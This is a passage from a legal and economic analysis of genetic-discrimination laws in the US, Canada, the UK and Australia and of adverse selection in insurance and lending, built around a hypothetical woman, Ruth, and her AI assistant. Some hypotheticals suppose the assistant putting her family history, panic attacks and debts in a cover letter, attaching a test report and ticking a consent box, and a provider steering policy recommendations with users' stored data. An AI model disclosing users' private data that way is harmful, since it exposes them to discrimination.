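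But the prohibitions cover only genetic tests, not family history. Lavery's *The new act to prohibit and prevent genetic discrimination*, a law firm's summary, describes these tests as analyses of DNA, RNA or chromosomes. If Ruth lived in Canada and had taken the Huntington's test, a life insurer could not demand the result, but the Act would not stop it from asking about her father, whose diagnosis alone would reveal her one-in-two risk.

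The Act's criminal form mattered when Quebec's government challenged it, because Canada's federal Parliament makes criminal law while the provinces have primary authority over contracts and insurance. Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that Parliament had exceeded its powers. In July 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act as valid criminal law by five votes to four. Three of the judges in the majority held that it protected autonomy, privacy, equality and public health, while the other two relied on health alone. The four dissenters considered it a regulation of contracts and insurance, and therefore a matter for the provinces.

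### Ruth's job application

Suppose Ruth applies for a job at a US company with 200 employees. Her AI assistant drafts a cover letter explaining her four months out of work. The letter mentions her father's Huntington's disease, her panic attacks and her gambling debts, and Ruth sends it without reading it closely.

GINA covers her father's disease. The company did not break the law by receiving the letter, because it did not ask for the information. It must now treat that part of the letter as a confidential medical record and may not reject her because of it. If an interviewer asks whether she has taken the test, the company violates the ban on acquiring genetic information, even if it later hires her.

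GINA does not cover Ruth's panic attacks because they are a condition she already has, and it would not cover them even if anxiety ran in her family. The ADA might protect her, however. The debt is not genetic information either, so GINA does not stop the company from asking about it or rejecting her because of it.

The outcome would be different if Ruth's father had the same problems. If he had a diagnosable panic disorder or gambling addiction, the condition would be part of her family medical history, and GINA would bar the company from using it against her.

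## Where genetic statutes stop, and how newer laws extend them

GINA does not protect Ruth when she asks her assistant to help her buy life insurance, because its insurance rules apply only to health insurance. State law governs life, disability and long-term care insurance, as UI Libraries' *US State Laws Regulating Genetic Discrimination in Insurance* (2024) explains. These policies matter greatly to someone at risk of Huntington's, which ends careers early, requires years of daily care and shortens lives. GINA does not cover loans either.

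GINA exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees, so federal law would not stop a small building firm from asking Ruth about her father. GINA also does not cover existing illnesses or non-genetic data that predicts disease. US regulators have cleared blood tests that measure proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease, according to Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. Someone could lose a job over a worrying result as easily as over a genetic one, but these tests do not look for gene variants, so they are not genetic tests under GINA.

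### Bans and caps in life insurance

Lawmakers have focused mostly on life insurance. Florida extended its rules to life and long-term care insurers in 2020. The Florida Senate's *Genetic information for insurance purposes* (2024) bars these insurers from refusing cover or charging more because of genetic information unless the applicant has a related diagnosis. They also may not ask for the information, use test results, or consider a person's decisions about testing, so they could not hold Ruth's choice to avoid the test against her.

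But Florida's definition of genetic information excludes answers to questions about family history. A life insurer there may ask Ruth whether either parent had Huntington's and charge her more for the one-in-two risk, although GINA would forbid a large employer to ask the same question. The ban on using test results also has no exception for favorable results. If a test showed that Ruth had not inherited the disease, an insurer that followed the text literally could not use the result to lower her premium.

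Louisiana started with a much weaker law. Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 703* (2021) stopped life, long-term care and annuity insurers from considering that someone had taken part in genetic research, unless the results were in the person's medical record or the person supplied them. Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 224 (HB 521)* (2024) extended the ban to ordinary genetic tests, and a 2025 amendment deleted the exception for medical records. However, the current text, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 22:918*, has a similar exception elsewhere. An insurer may still consider genetic information in a medical record if it is relevant to illness or death and the insurer's reasoning is actuarially sound, conditions that a positive Huntington's result would easily meet.

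Some countries vary the rule with the size of the policy. The UK relies largely on a voluntary code, which the government and the Association of British Insurers agreed in 2018. Insurers promised not to ask for the results of predictive genetic tests, except for Huntington's results when someone wants more than £500,000 of life cover. In Switzerland, a statute lets insurers ask for certain results that the applicant already has if the life cover exceeds 400,000 francs. Singapore's 2021 moratorium, like the UK code, named particular tests, and allowed insurers to ask for a Huntington's result above S$2 million of life cover.

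Caps are a response to adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are high risks to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot charge them more for that risk. With a cap, someone with a bad result can buy a modest policy at the ordinary price, but cannot keep the result secret and buy a very large one. A cap also makes the rule harder for an AI agent to follow. Ruth's assistant could not decide whether to disclose a test result until it knew how much cover she wanted, and might have to change its decision if she raised the amount.

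### Australia's 2026 ban

Under an industry moratorium that began in 2019, Australian life insurers could ask for genetic results only when an applicant wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover. The limits were lower for other products, such as critical illness cover (A$200,000) and income protection (A$4,000 a month). A Monash University report found this voluntary system inadequate in 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026). Parliament then passed a ban that applies to policies of any size and took effect on 8 October 2026.

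The ban covers test results and whether a person or a genetic relative has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to take one. An insurer may not ask for this information or for anything likely to contain it, such as a complete medical file. Leaving the information out does not count as misrepresentation, so the insurer cannot reject a later claim because of the omission. An agent that fills in forms needs this rule, because without it, withholding a fact to protect Ruth's privacy could leave her family without a payout.

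Applicants may still volunteer favourable results. As Regulation Tomorrow sets out, an insurer may use a result only if all of these conditions hold:

- the applicant, their doctor or their agent knowingly provided it
- the insurer did not solicit it
- the applicant or their agent consented in writing to its use
- using it did not disadvantage anyone whom the policy covers or benefits.

If Ruth tested negative, she could use the result to avoid paying extra because of her father's illness. If she tested positive and her assistant carelessly attached the report to her application, the insurer would have to ignore it. The last condition protects her even if the assistant leaks the information and ticks the consent box.

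The Australian Human Rights Commission still objected to letting an agent consent on an applicant's behalf, according to Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee report on the bill. It was concerned about insurance brokers, who have a financial interest in the sale. An AI assistant that earns commission on policies would have the same conflict, though it is unclear whether the law would treat software as such an agent.

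When some applicants volunteer good test results, premiums can also rise for those who have none to share. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with Huntington's. On average, 50 of them carry the gene variant. If 20 take the test and the 10 with good results tell the insurer, the remaining 90 include all 50 carriers, so their average risk rises from 50% to about 56%. An insurer that bases its charge for family history on past claims would eventually charge Ruth more, even though it had learned nothing new about her.

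The ban does not cover diagnosed illness. This distinction is awkward for Huntington's, because the inherited risk and the disease have the same name. Draft regulations, described in the Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), therefore list Huntington's among 14 predispositions for which testing information is protected. A diagnosis based on symptoms is not protected, even if a genetic test contributed to it. Insurers may also use the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in a relative, so Ruth would have to disclose her father's illness if the insurer asked.

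An insurer might also guess a test result from someone's medical care, since frequent screening or preventive medication can suggest that they carry a dangerous variant. An assistant that manages Ruth's calendar could therefore reveal a good deal about her risk without mentioning a test. The Human Rights Commission wanted the ban to cover such inferences, and another submission to Parliament proposed covering risk scores and other proxies that draw heavily on genetic data. The enacted definition, as Regulation Tomorrow describes it, includes neither proposal.

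### California's AB 1798

California's governor signed AB 1798 on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 897 of that year's statutes. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), has no expiry date. It also sets no starting date, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers life and disability insurance, but not health insurance. It does not name long-term care insurance, so whether it covers a long-term care policy depends on how the state's insurance code classifies that policy.

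California previously let these insurers require a genetic test for some policies, with the applicant's written consent. Under AB 1798, an insurer may not:

- require a test, or ask whether the applicant or a relative has taken one
- request genetic information, or commission an investigative report on the applicant that seeks it
- refuse cover, limit it or charge more because of a test result
- consider a person's decisions about genetic testing
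- use or disclose a person's full genome.

Insurers are still allowed to read an applicant's medical record, which may contain genetic results. The law's limits on acquiring genetic results don't cover results received this way, so it relies instead on a ban on using them in underwriting, directly or indirectly. Ruth would have to trust the insurer to ignore a result that its underwriter or underwriting software had already read.

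The ban on use has one exception, which lets an insurer consider a result to rule out "an adverse finding based on the individual's medical record". The result must be in the medical record, and the applicant must have consented in writing or provided the result to the insurer. If Ruth's record noted her father's disease, for instance, a negative test could show that she had not inherited it.

The Australian exception is safer for applicants than California's because it depends on the outcome rather than the insurer's purpose. California's law is unclear about what happens if an insurer looks for a reassuring result and finds a bad one. The general ban on adverse decisions suggests that the insurer must ignore the bad result, but the exception applies "notwithstanding" that ban. The law allows the insurance commissioner to write a regulation that could settle this.

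Consumer DNA tests, such as those sold by 23andMe, never qualify for the exception, so their results cannot count for or against an applicant. A separate California law from 2021 forbids consumer testing companies to disclose genetic data to insurers or employers. That law does not bind other companies, so if Ruth pasted a 23andMe report into a chat, it would not stop her assistant's provider from disclosing the result.

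Two April analyses of the bill describe provisions that were later dropped. *Genetic testing for life and disability insurance* (California Assembly Committee on Insurance, 2026) describes a version that also restricted biomarkers, which are measurable signs of how the body is working, such as protein levels in the blood. An amendment eight days later would have let insurers use genetic results from medical records for policies above $1.5 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (2026). The enacted law gives the same protection for policies of any size. It has no rule on biomarkers, and its definition of genetic information excludes routine blood tests unless they are conducted to obtain genetic information.

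An insurer that misuses genetic information, or negligently discloses it, owes the person up to $5,000 per violation. If the misuse is knowing or habitual, or the disclosure is wilful, the range is $1,000 to $10,000. The person can also recover compensation for actual harm, and a harmful disclosure can lead to a year in jail. The commissioner can separately impose penalties of $1,500 to $5,000 for ordinary violations and $15,000 to $100,000 for each knowing or habitual one. A single inadvertent act that produces wrong premiums for many customers counts as one violation, which could greatly reduce the penalties if a pricing model had included genetic data by mistake.

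The table shows what a life insurer could do with three facts about Ruth under these laws and the UK code.

| Place | A test showing that she carries the variant | A test showing that she does not | Her father's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | May not use it | No exception for good results | May use it |
| Louisiana | May use it if it is in her medical record and actuarially relevant | May use it if she provides it | May use it |
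| United Kingdom | May ask for it above £500,000 of cover | May use it if she volunteers it | May use it |
| Australia | May not use it | May use it with written consent | May use it |
| California | May not use it, though the exception is unclear | May use it if it is in her medical record and not from a consumer test | Probably may use it |

California's entry for her father is uncertain because the law doesn't count questions about family history as genetic information, but it does bar insurers from using information derived from a relative's test results. Doctors often confirm Huntington's with a genetic test, so his diagnosis could be treated as family history or as information derived from a test.

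Like Canada's Act, these laws do little for Ruth, because her father's diagnosis, not a test result, could raise her premium.

### Illinois and data that is not genetic

Illinois addressed a different gap with SB 2886, which extends the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act to biomarkers from 1 January 2027. Inside Privacy's *Illinois expands genetic privacy law to biomarkers* quotes a broad definition of a biomarker as any characteristic "objectively measured and evaluated as an indicator" of normal biological processes, disease processes or responses to treatment. Biomarker testing means analysing a sample of tissue, blood or other fluid. An Alzheimer's blood test clearly qualifies, and an ordinary cholesterol test appears to.

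The law bars insurers from seeking biomarker test results for accident and health policies or using them in underwriting. As in Australia, people may volunteer favourable results. Employers may not request biomarker information as a condition of employment. The version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *SB2886*, also forbids employers to buy this information or let it affect hiring or pay. That version defines an employer as anyone who employs people in the state, so it also covers the small firms that GINA exempts.

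The wording could cover some of the data in an assistant's memory. A resting heart rate from Ruth's watch is an objectively measured characteristic, even though no laboratory has analysed a sample. The employment rule mentions biomarkers as well as biomarker testing, so an employer that asked her assistant for the heart rate might break the rule. Her own description of a racing heart before meetings probably would not count, because it is not a measurement.

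SB 2886 does little to restrict life insurers. It stops consumer testing companies from giving them biomarker data without written consent, but its main insurance rules apply to health insurance, and the Senate version exempts most long-term care policies from the underwriting ban. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026), would cover life, disability and long-term care insurers and was awaiting a second reading in the Senate in February 2026. For now, Illinois protects the results of an Alzheimer's blood test from employers and health insurers. California protects genetic results from life insurers, but not the results of that blood test.

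### Proposals to extend the model beyond genes

Areheart and Roberts see GINA as a blueprint for employee privacy and would build on its limits on what employers may obtain. If those limits covered other personal information, an employer could not request or buy it, and would have to keep separately anything it received by accident. An employer could not ask a data broker for Ruth's gambling debts or ask her assistant to summarise her state of mind. She would not have to prove that the information had influenced a decision.

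It is difficult to decide which questions employers may still ask. GINA has no exception for job-related genetic information, but a wider privacy law would need exceptions for particular jobs. Ruth works in accounts, for example, and an employer might argue that someone with large gambling debts should not control its payments. Such exceptions would give employers an incentive to describe more jobs as sensitive.

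The Americans with Disabilities Act bars discrimination against people who have a disability, have had one, or whom an employer regards as having an impairment now. In *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2017), US law professor Sharona Hoffman proposed extending it to people whom an employer regards as likely to develop an impairment. She was concerned that employers could make such predictions using data from social media, wellness programmes and data brokers, and reject healthy applicants as a result.

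Hoffman's proposal fits agent memory well because it applies regardless of the type of data behind a prediction. If an employer inferred from Ruth's late-night messages that she would develop depression, and rejected her for it, she could bring a claim even though no doctor had tested her. But she would have to discover the prediction first. The proposal would not cover the debts unless the employer treated them as a sign of future illness. Firms with fewer than 15 employees would remain exempt, because the disability law has the same threshold as GINA.

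### Whether genes deserve special treatment

Critics of genetic statutes argue that genetic information doesn't deserve more protection than other health information. A life insurer may charge more for high blood pressure or a parent's early death, but not for a gene variant that carries the same risk. Trade groups opposing AB 1798 argued that a life insurer has only one chance to assess an applicant, since it cannot later raise the premium or cancel the policy while the customer keeps paying. They wanted both sides to have the same medical information at the start. If applicants can keep bad results to themselves, other customers may have to pay more.

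The California Assembly Committee on Insurance replied that insurers already forgo some information for the sake of fairness. For example, California bars life insurers from using race, even where it correlates with mortality, and insurers spread the cost across all customers. In the committee's view, the central question is whether genetic information is more like race or medical history.

Ricardo Lara, the insurance commissioner who sponsored the bill, argued that genes differ from ordinary underwriting factors because they usually indicate only a remote chance of disease. That is a good reason to distrust many genetic predictions, but it doesn't apply to Huntington's, where a positive test is more informative than almost anything else in a medical file. It also doesn't justify protecting genes more than other weak predictors.

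The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection emphasised that people cannot change their genes and that a genetic test can reveal information about their relatives. Other information can have both features. Ruth cannot change her father's diagnosis, and telling her assistant about it reveals his health information without a DNA test. But these features distinguish genetic information from a debt, which she can repay.

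A stronger defence, and the one behind GINA itself, is that fear of discrimination deters people from testing. Supporters of the California bill cited a randomised study in which 28% of people declined genomic research because they feared insurance discrimination. In an Australian study of families with bowel cancer, the share who declined testing more than doubled when researchers explained the possible effect on insurance, according to a submission quoted by the Parliament of Australia. People who decline lose a chance to prevent illness, and studies have fewer participants.

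The same reasoning applies to an assistant if people stop asking it for help with addiction or panic attacks, though the genetic studies do not show how many would. If deterrence is the reason for protecting information, its source does not matter, and a law limited to genes is too narrow. Widening the law would be easier in employment than in life insurance. An employer can usually judge whether Ruth can do a job now without predicting her health. But a life insurer barred from every health prediction would have little left to underwrite with, and its other customers would bear the cost.

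The table matches the gaps in GINA to information that Ruth's assistant might hold.

| Gap in GINA | Information in the assistant's memory | Law or proposal that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | A genetic test result, or a conversation about whether to take the test | Florida, Australia and California |
| Family history in life insurance | Her father's diagnosis | None of the life insurance laws compared here clearly does |
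| Disability and long-term care insurance | A genetic test result | California for disability insurance, Florida for long-term care |
| Loans | A genetic test report saved with her loan documents | Canada's Act, which bars lenders from demanding it |
| Employers with fewer than 15 employees | A cover letter mentioning her father's disease | Illinois |
| Symptoms that have already appeared | Panic attacks and medical appointments | No genetic statute; the Americans with Disabilities Act if they amount to a disability |
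| Biological data that is not genetic | An Alzheimer's blood test, or possibly heart-rate data from a watch | Illinois for employment, and for blood tests in health insurance |
| Predictions from behaviour | An inference that she will develop depression | Hoffman's proposal, for employment |
| Facts unrelated to health | Gambling debts | Areheart and Roberts' approach, if lawmakers extend it to finances, for employment |

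## What happens to insurance and credit when information is withheld

An insurer that isn't allowed to ask about a risk still has to pay for it, so it spreads the cost over all its customers. How much each customer pays depends largely on how people act when they know something about themselves that the insurer doesn't.

### The arithmetic of adverse selection

Suppose 1,000 people want insurance. For 990 of them, one unit of cover costs the insurer $100 a year in expected claims. For the other ten, who have had a bad test result, it costs $1,000. The insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone the same. Leaving out expenses and profit, it breaks even when

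price = total expected claims ÷ units of cover sold.

| What the customers do | Expected claims | Units sold | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys one unit | $109,000 | 1,000 | $109 |
| The ten buy five units each | $149,000 | 1,040 | $143 |
| The ten buy five units each, and a fifth of the others leave | $129,200 | 842 | $153 |
| A cap holds the ten to two units each, and nobody leaves | $119,000 | 1,010 | $118 |

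Covering the ten on equal terms adds $9 to everyone else's price, which is the subsidy that a ban on using test results is meant to create. Most of the increase comes afterwards, when the ten buy more coverage because the price is low for their risk. Some low-risk customers then leave, which raises the price for the rest and may drive out more of them, a process economists call a death spiral. If all 990 left, the price would be $1,000. A cap on policy size works well here because it limits the extra buying by the ten.

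### The insurers' case

Withheld information threatens life insurers more than most companies, because they set a price once and may have to honour it for decades. In *Genetic Testing in Underwriting*, Born (2019) modelled 10,000 healthy men aged 40 who each buy a ten-year policy worth $100,000. If 500 of them drop their policies each year, the insurer breaks even at $226.30 a year per customer. If a few of the men know they are bad risks, and the average chance of death is higher by 0.00005 a year, deaths over the decade rise from 188 to 192 and the fund runs out in the tenth year. The insurer should have charged $231, but it can correct the price only for the next group of customers. If it has underestimated mortality by 20%, the fund runs out by the fifth year.

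Insurers also count on some customers to stop paying before they die. Someone with a bad test result is likely to keep paying. When fewer people drop out, Born's fund runs short of money, even if death rates stay the same.

Born chose these scenarios to illustrate the mechanism, and the fund has no reserves or profit margin, so any error would empty it. For that reason, the size of the error matters. *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality* (Lombardo, 2018), which an actuary at the reinsurer Munich Re wrote for the Society of Actuaries, gives the main US estimate. According to Born's summary, the model covers 13 genes. If insurers knew applicants' family history but not their test results, claims on new policies would cost 4% to 8% more. If they knew neither, the increase would be 5% to 10%. These costs are real but far below the 20% error that ruins Born's insurer. The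 estimates also suggest that hiding family history as well, which would help Ruth most, would add fairly little.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade body, adds that the people who leave will be those with the least money. Lobbyists at an industry panel described low- and middle-income customers as "pretty price sensitive", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*. ACLI's *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions* (2026) also argues that public spending could rise, because people without private cover eventually turn to Medi-Cal, California's public health programme for people on low incomes. Its main evidence is that the number of Medi-Cal members using long-term care rose 20% between 2017 and 2022, after a state programme for private long-term care insurance stopped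 working properly. This is weak support for ACLI's claim about AB 1798, then still a bill, because ACLI does not trace the programme's troubles to any limit on genetic information.

### Why the record so far settles little

Supporters of bans can cite the California Assembly Committee on Insurance, which found that life insurance remains viable in France, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and Singapore, all of which have bans. The committee cautioned that several of these countries have public health care, which may change how often a genetic risk ends in illness. It also found no significant retreat by life insurers in Florida in the six years after the state's 2020 law, and no unusual rise in premiums.

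Insurers reply that most of the policies sold since 2020 won't pay out for many years. Lombardo's model supports them. In it, claims rise by less than 1% in the first ten years, and the increase grows to more than 5% over the next twenty. Florida's six years without visible problems are therefore to be expected whether the ban is harmless or eventually proves expensive. A better early test would be to check applications for people with bad results taking out unusually large policies, since that should be visible long before it affects claims.

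### What people do when they learn their risk

Researchers have run that kind of test on long-term care insurance, using the APOE gene, whose e4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005) followed 148 healthy people, each with a parent who had the disease, for a year. The participants were in a randomised trial in which only some learned their APOE result. About 17% of those who learned that they carried e4 changed their long-term care cover, compared with 2% of those who learned that they didn't and 4% of those who got no result.

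The groups were small, so the 17% amounts to eight people. Based on their own checks, the researchers called the finding only suggestive. They found no significant change in life, health or disability insurance. Born also cites two studies of women tested for a breast cancer gene, and neither could confirm adverse selection in life insurance.

A second trial produced a similar result. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) reports that 23.7% of e4 carriers had changed their cover or planned to, compared with 8.7% of people with two copies of the most common variant. But *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, notes that only carriers who had volunteered for the trial on their own initiative intended to change their cover. The average person who gets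 a result may be less inclined to do so.

Taylor and colleagues also measured how much riskier carriers are to insure. In a separate survey of older people in North Carolina, 12.7% of e4 carriers moved to a nursing home, compared with 10.1% of people with the common variant. Carriers were much keener to buy cover but only somewhat more likely to need a nursing home, so their purchases would raise premiums less than the trial results alone suggest. The difference in cost could be larger than the difference in nursing home use, since Alzheimer's causes the longest and most expensive claims.

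The strongest evidence concerns Huntington's disease, the risk Ruth herself faces. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) uses data on about 1,000 people who each had a parent with the disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About 25% had long-term care insurance, compared with 10% of the general population. Among those who later took the test and learned that they carried the mutation, nearly half had this insurance, and most of the increase came after the test. The tested group was small, and the researchers had to infer test results from participants' later symptoms and answers. Still, chance decides which children inherit the mutation, so carriers and non-carriers should otherwise be alike.

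Huntington's affects about one person in 10,000, too few to change the price of insurance much. Oster and colleagues asked how common such knowledge would have to become to affect prices more. In their model, a single insurer sells to high- and low-risk customers at one price. When the high-risk group reaches about 3% of the market, the insurer makes more money by selling only to them, at a price that nobody else will pay. If everyone eligible in 2009 had been tested for the relevant genes, the high-risk group would have reached only about 0.1%. Customers as a whole gain from keeping results private until the group reaches the 3% threshold. After that, secrecy leaves low-risk people without cover and no longer helps high-risk people, who already pay the full cost of their risk.

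### Scores built from many genes

Most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up these effects to estimate a person's risk, and unlike the Huntington's test, it is informative about almost everyone. Older actuarial models, which mostly covered single genes, often predicted that testing would cause little adverse selection. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, revised May 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion for critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease.

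The researchers used genetic and medical records from the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. They first sorted people as an insurer would, by age, weight, smoking, family history and similar factors. People whose predicted risk was within 25% of the average formed one class and paid the same price. The researchers then added the genetic scores, which customers could see and the insurer could not, and measured how much risk varied within the class.

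To summarise the spread they used a measure called the implicit tax. For a customer with risk r, let A be the average risk of everyone whose risk is r or higher. The tax is

t(r) = [A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [r ÷ (1 − r)] − 1.

It gives the extra that this customer would have to pay, relative to a fair price for her own risk, if she shared a policy with everyone at least as risky as she is. With r at 10% and A at 15%, the tax is 59%. The economist Nathaniel Hendren had earlier estimated taxes of 7% to 35% in insurance markets that worked, and 43% to 83% in markets where insurers had stopped selling. Azevedo and colleagues report the lowest tax found up to the 80th percentile of risk. These are their results for a policy covering several diseases:

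| What customers know | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk factors only | 9% | 9% |
| Today's genetic scores as well | 31% | 27% |
| Future scores, cautious estimate | 54% | 46% |
| Future scores, upper estimate | 244% | 146% |

They also modeled supply and demand for a policy covering heart conditions. Without genetic information, 30% of people bought it. With today's genetic scores the share fell to 21.4%, and with future scores the market disappeared.

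These results assume that every customer has a score and uses it sensibly. If only 10% of people have one, selection stays low even with the best future scores. At 50%, the policy covering several diseases is just short of Hendren's danger zone under the cautious estimate and inside it under the upper one. Markets for critical illness insurance are growing, which fits the low rate of testing today. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the scores may be neither especially predictive nor diagnostic for insurers. But *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting* (Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger, 2022) found that, in life insurance, scores could identify people whose median lifespan was 2.6 years shorter, after adjusting for other factors.

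### Loss coverage

All these studies treat adverse selection as harmful, but the actuary Guy Thomas disputes this in *Insurance and adverse selection* (2017). He judges an insurance market by its loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for. In his example, ten people each stand to lose one unit. Eight have a 1% chance of the loss and two have a 4% chance, so the group's expected losses total 0.16 units.

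| Pricing | Who buys | Price | Insured losses | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person pays for their own risk | 4 low, 1 high | 0.01 or 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |
| One price, some adverse selection | 1 low, 2 high | 0.03 | 0.09 | 56% |
| One price, severe adverse selection | 1 high | 0.04 | 0.04 | 25% |

With one price, fewer people have insurance and they pay more on average. But the people who gain cover are more likely to need it, so insurance pays for more of the losses. In the last row, the remaining low-risk customer has left, and insurance no longer pays for more of the losses than it would with separate prices.

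Whether a ban leads to the second row or the third depends on how many low-risk people leave when the price goes up. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, suppose that with individual prices all 990 low-risk people buy one unit, but only five of the ten high-risk people can afford $1,000. Insurance then covers $104,000 of the $109,000 in expected losses. If all ten buy at a single price, coverage improves as long as fewer than 50 of the 990 leave. The ban therefore passes Thomas's test if a price rise of about 9% drives away less than 5% of low-risk customers. *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities* works out the general conditions and concludes that they may be realistic for some insurance markets.

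Many economists would object that loss coverage ignores the three low-risk people in Thomas's example who lost their cover. They would prefer to maximise expected utility, which measures how well off people are, allowing for their dislike of risk. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* replies that utility, unlike insured losses, can't be observed. That is a good practical reason to measure loss coverage, but the three people have still lost their cover. The argument shows that higher premiums and fewer customers are not enough to prove that a ban does harm. An insurer would have to show that uninsured losses have grown.

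### Unravelling and the limits of consent

Ruth might expect to be safe if nobody can see her information without her permission. Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that this control can defeat itself. In the classic illustration, a seller has a closed crate that the buyer knows can hold at most 100 oranges. The seller may stay silent about the number inside but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

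The same thing can happen to the 100 applicants in the earlier example who each had a parent with Huntington's. Ten good test results raised the average risk among the rest to about 56%. Forty would raise it to 83%, and results from all 50 non-carriers would raise it to 100%. Ruth, who has chosen not to know her status, would then pay a carrier's price, even though nobody had asked her for a test result and everyone who disclosed one had consented.

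Peppet discusses "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules. A "don't ask" rule still lets people volunteer favorable information. A "don't tell" rule would forbid people to reveal facts about themselves, which goes further than the disclosure rules that bind companies. A "don't use" rule makes volunteering information pointless. Peppet accepts that "don't tell" and "don't use" rules are paternalistic, because they override the wishes of people who would benefit from speaking. *Let Floridians Use Their Own Personal Information*, from the insurers' group ACLI, similarly argues that a ban would stop people from using their own records to get a lower rate.

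The complaint is fair, but the lower rate has a cost for others. Florida makes no exception for good results, so while Ruth remains untested, insurers can't compare her with people who have taken the test. The exceptions in Australia and California allow that comparison.

Unravelling is rarely complete, because proof can be hard to get. The Huntington's test usually involves counselling and may bring unbearable news, and Oster and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of at-risk people take it. Careful driving is much easier to prove. Peppet describes drivers who let the insurer Progressive monitor their cars in exchange for up to 25% off their premiums. He also imagined a "personal prospectus", a file of verified bank, health and education records that someone could share with a click. An assistant connected to Ruth's bank and medical accounts comes close to being one. If a lender offers a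 discount to anyone whose assistant confirms that they have made no betting payments, most people can easily accept, so the lender can guess that Ruth hasn't accepted because she has made some.

A firewall that lets information through whenever the user consents gives weak protection when consenting earns a discount. For the facts that matter most, the ban on use has to apply even if the user wants to waive it.

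### When an agent holds the knowledge

Taylor and colleagues considered what happens when the customer, the insurer, both or neither know a genetic result. If only the customer knows, adverse selection follows. If only the insurer knows, the result is what they call "adverse underwriting". The insurer quotes a high price without explaining it, and the customer, who doesn't know her risk, may turn down a fair offer. In 2010 they wrote that adverse underwriting did not yet exist. A persistent agent could make both imbalances worse.

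Few customers exploit what they know about their own risks. Only eight of the 48 carriers in the first Alzheimer's trial changed their cover. But an assistant could combine Ruth's family history with data from her watch, compare policies and advise her to buy before she takes the test. Azevedo and colleagues point out that testing companies and online calculators already combine customers' risks for them. An assistant could do the same for people who would never look for a calculator. If assistants do this, models that assume well-informed customers will become more realistic, and bans will cost more than past behaviour suggests.

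The agent's records may also support a conclusion Ruth hasn't reached. Suppose her typing has slowed and she has begun to miss appointments. These could be early signs of Huntington's, or she may just be busy. If the agent responds by recommending a large policy, other customers bear a cost Ruth never meant to impose. If the insurer asks about symptoms, she may honestly answer that she has none while her agent holds evidence that she does. It is unclear whether an insurer could later treat those records as something she knew.

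If the provider passes the pattern to an insurer, it enables adverse underwriting. The provider could also do this without sharing any health data, by recommending a cheap policy only to users whose records look healthy. That insurer would attract low-risk customers without asking them about their health, and its competitors would have a riskier pool and higher prices. Only a limit on how the provider uses its memory to make recommendations would prevent this.

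A firewall between the agent and the insurer protects Ruth from adverse underwriting, but the agent still gives her an advantage over the insurer. Capping policy size is the simplest way to limit what that advantage costs everyone else.

### Loans and jobs

None of these studies measured lending, but part of the argument applies there too. Suppose 900 borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting and 100 have a 20% chance. If a default loses the whole loan and the lender's own funds cost nothing, the lender breaks even by charging the first group 2% interest and the second group 25%. If it can't tell them apart, it breaks even by charging everyone about 4%. That rate is a bargain for the riskier group, who may borrow more, while safer borrowers may look elsewhere.

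Lenders are in some ways less exposed than life insurers, because many loans last only a few years and a lender can check income, existing debts and past repayments. In the study of polygenic scores, selection within a price class depended mainly on what the score added to the facts the insurer already had. By the same logic, hiding Ruth's $11,000 debt would matter a good deal to a lender, but hiding that it came from betting would matter only as far as betting predicts default among people with the same debts and payment history. A firewall could disclose the amount of the debt and withhold its cause, and lenders could measure the resulting cost.

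Loss coverage is a poor measure for judging credit. An insurance payment helps someone who has suffered a loss, so directing more cover to high-risk people has an obvious benefit. A loan that Ruth cannot repay leaves her with more debt. Withholding information could therefore hurt her as well as the lender, especially if she borrows to keep betting.

The case for letting employers see such information is weaker still. Someone at risk of Huntington's may prefer a job with generous sick pay, but she can't take five jobs the way she might buy five times as much insurance. An employer also sees her work after hiring her, whereas a life insurer can't change its price after selling the policy. The employer may bear some costs of illness through absences or a health plan, but these are usually a small part of what it gains or loses from hiring someone.

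Unravelling, however, is as much of a threat in hiring as in insurance. Peppet describes a background-check service that let job applicants add verified drug tests to their records and called the feature "résumé enhancement". If applicants' assistants could just as easily certify that their users have no gambling debts or history of panic attacks, an employer could prefer the applicants who supplied the certificate and would not need to ask Ruth anything.

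## Rules that already limit reuse in lending, insurance and hiring

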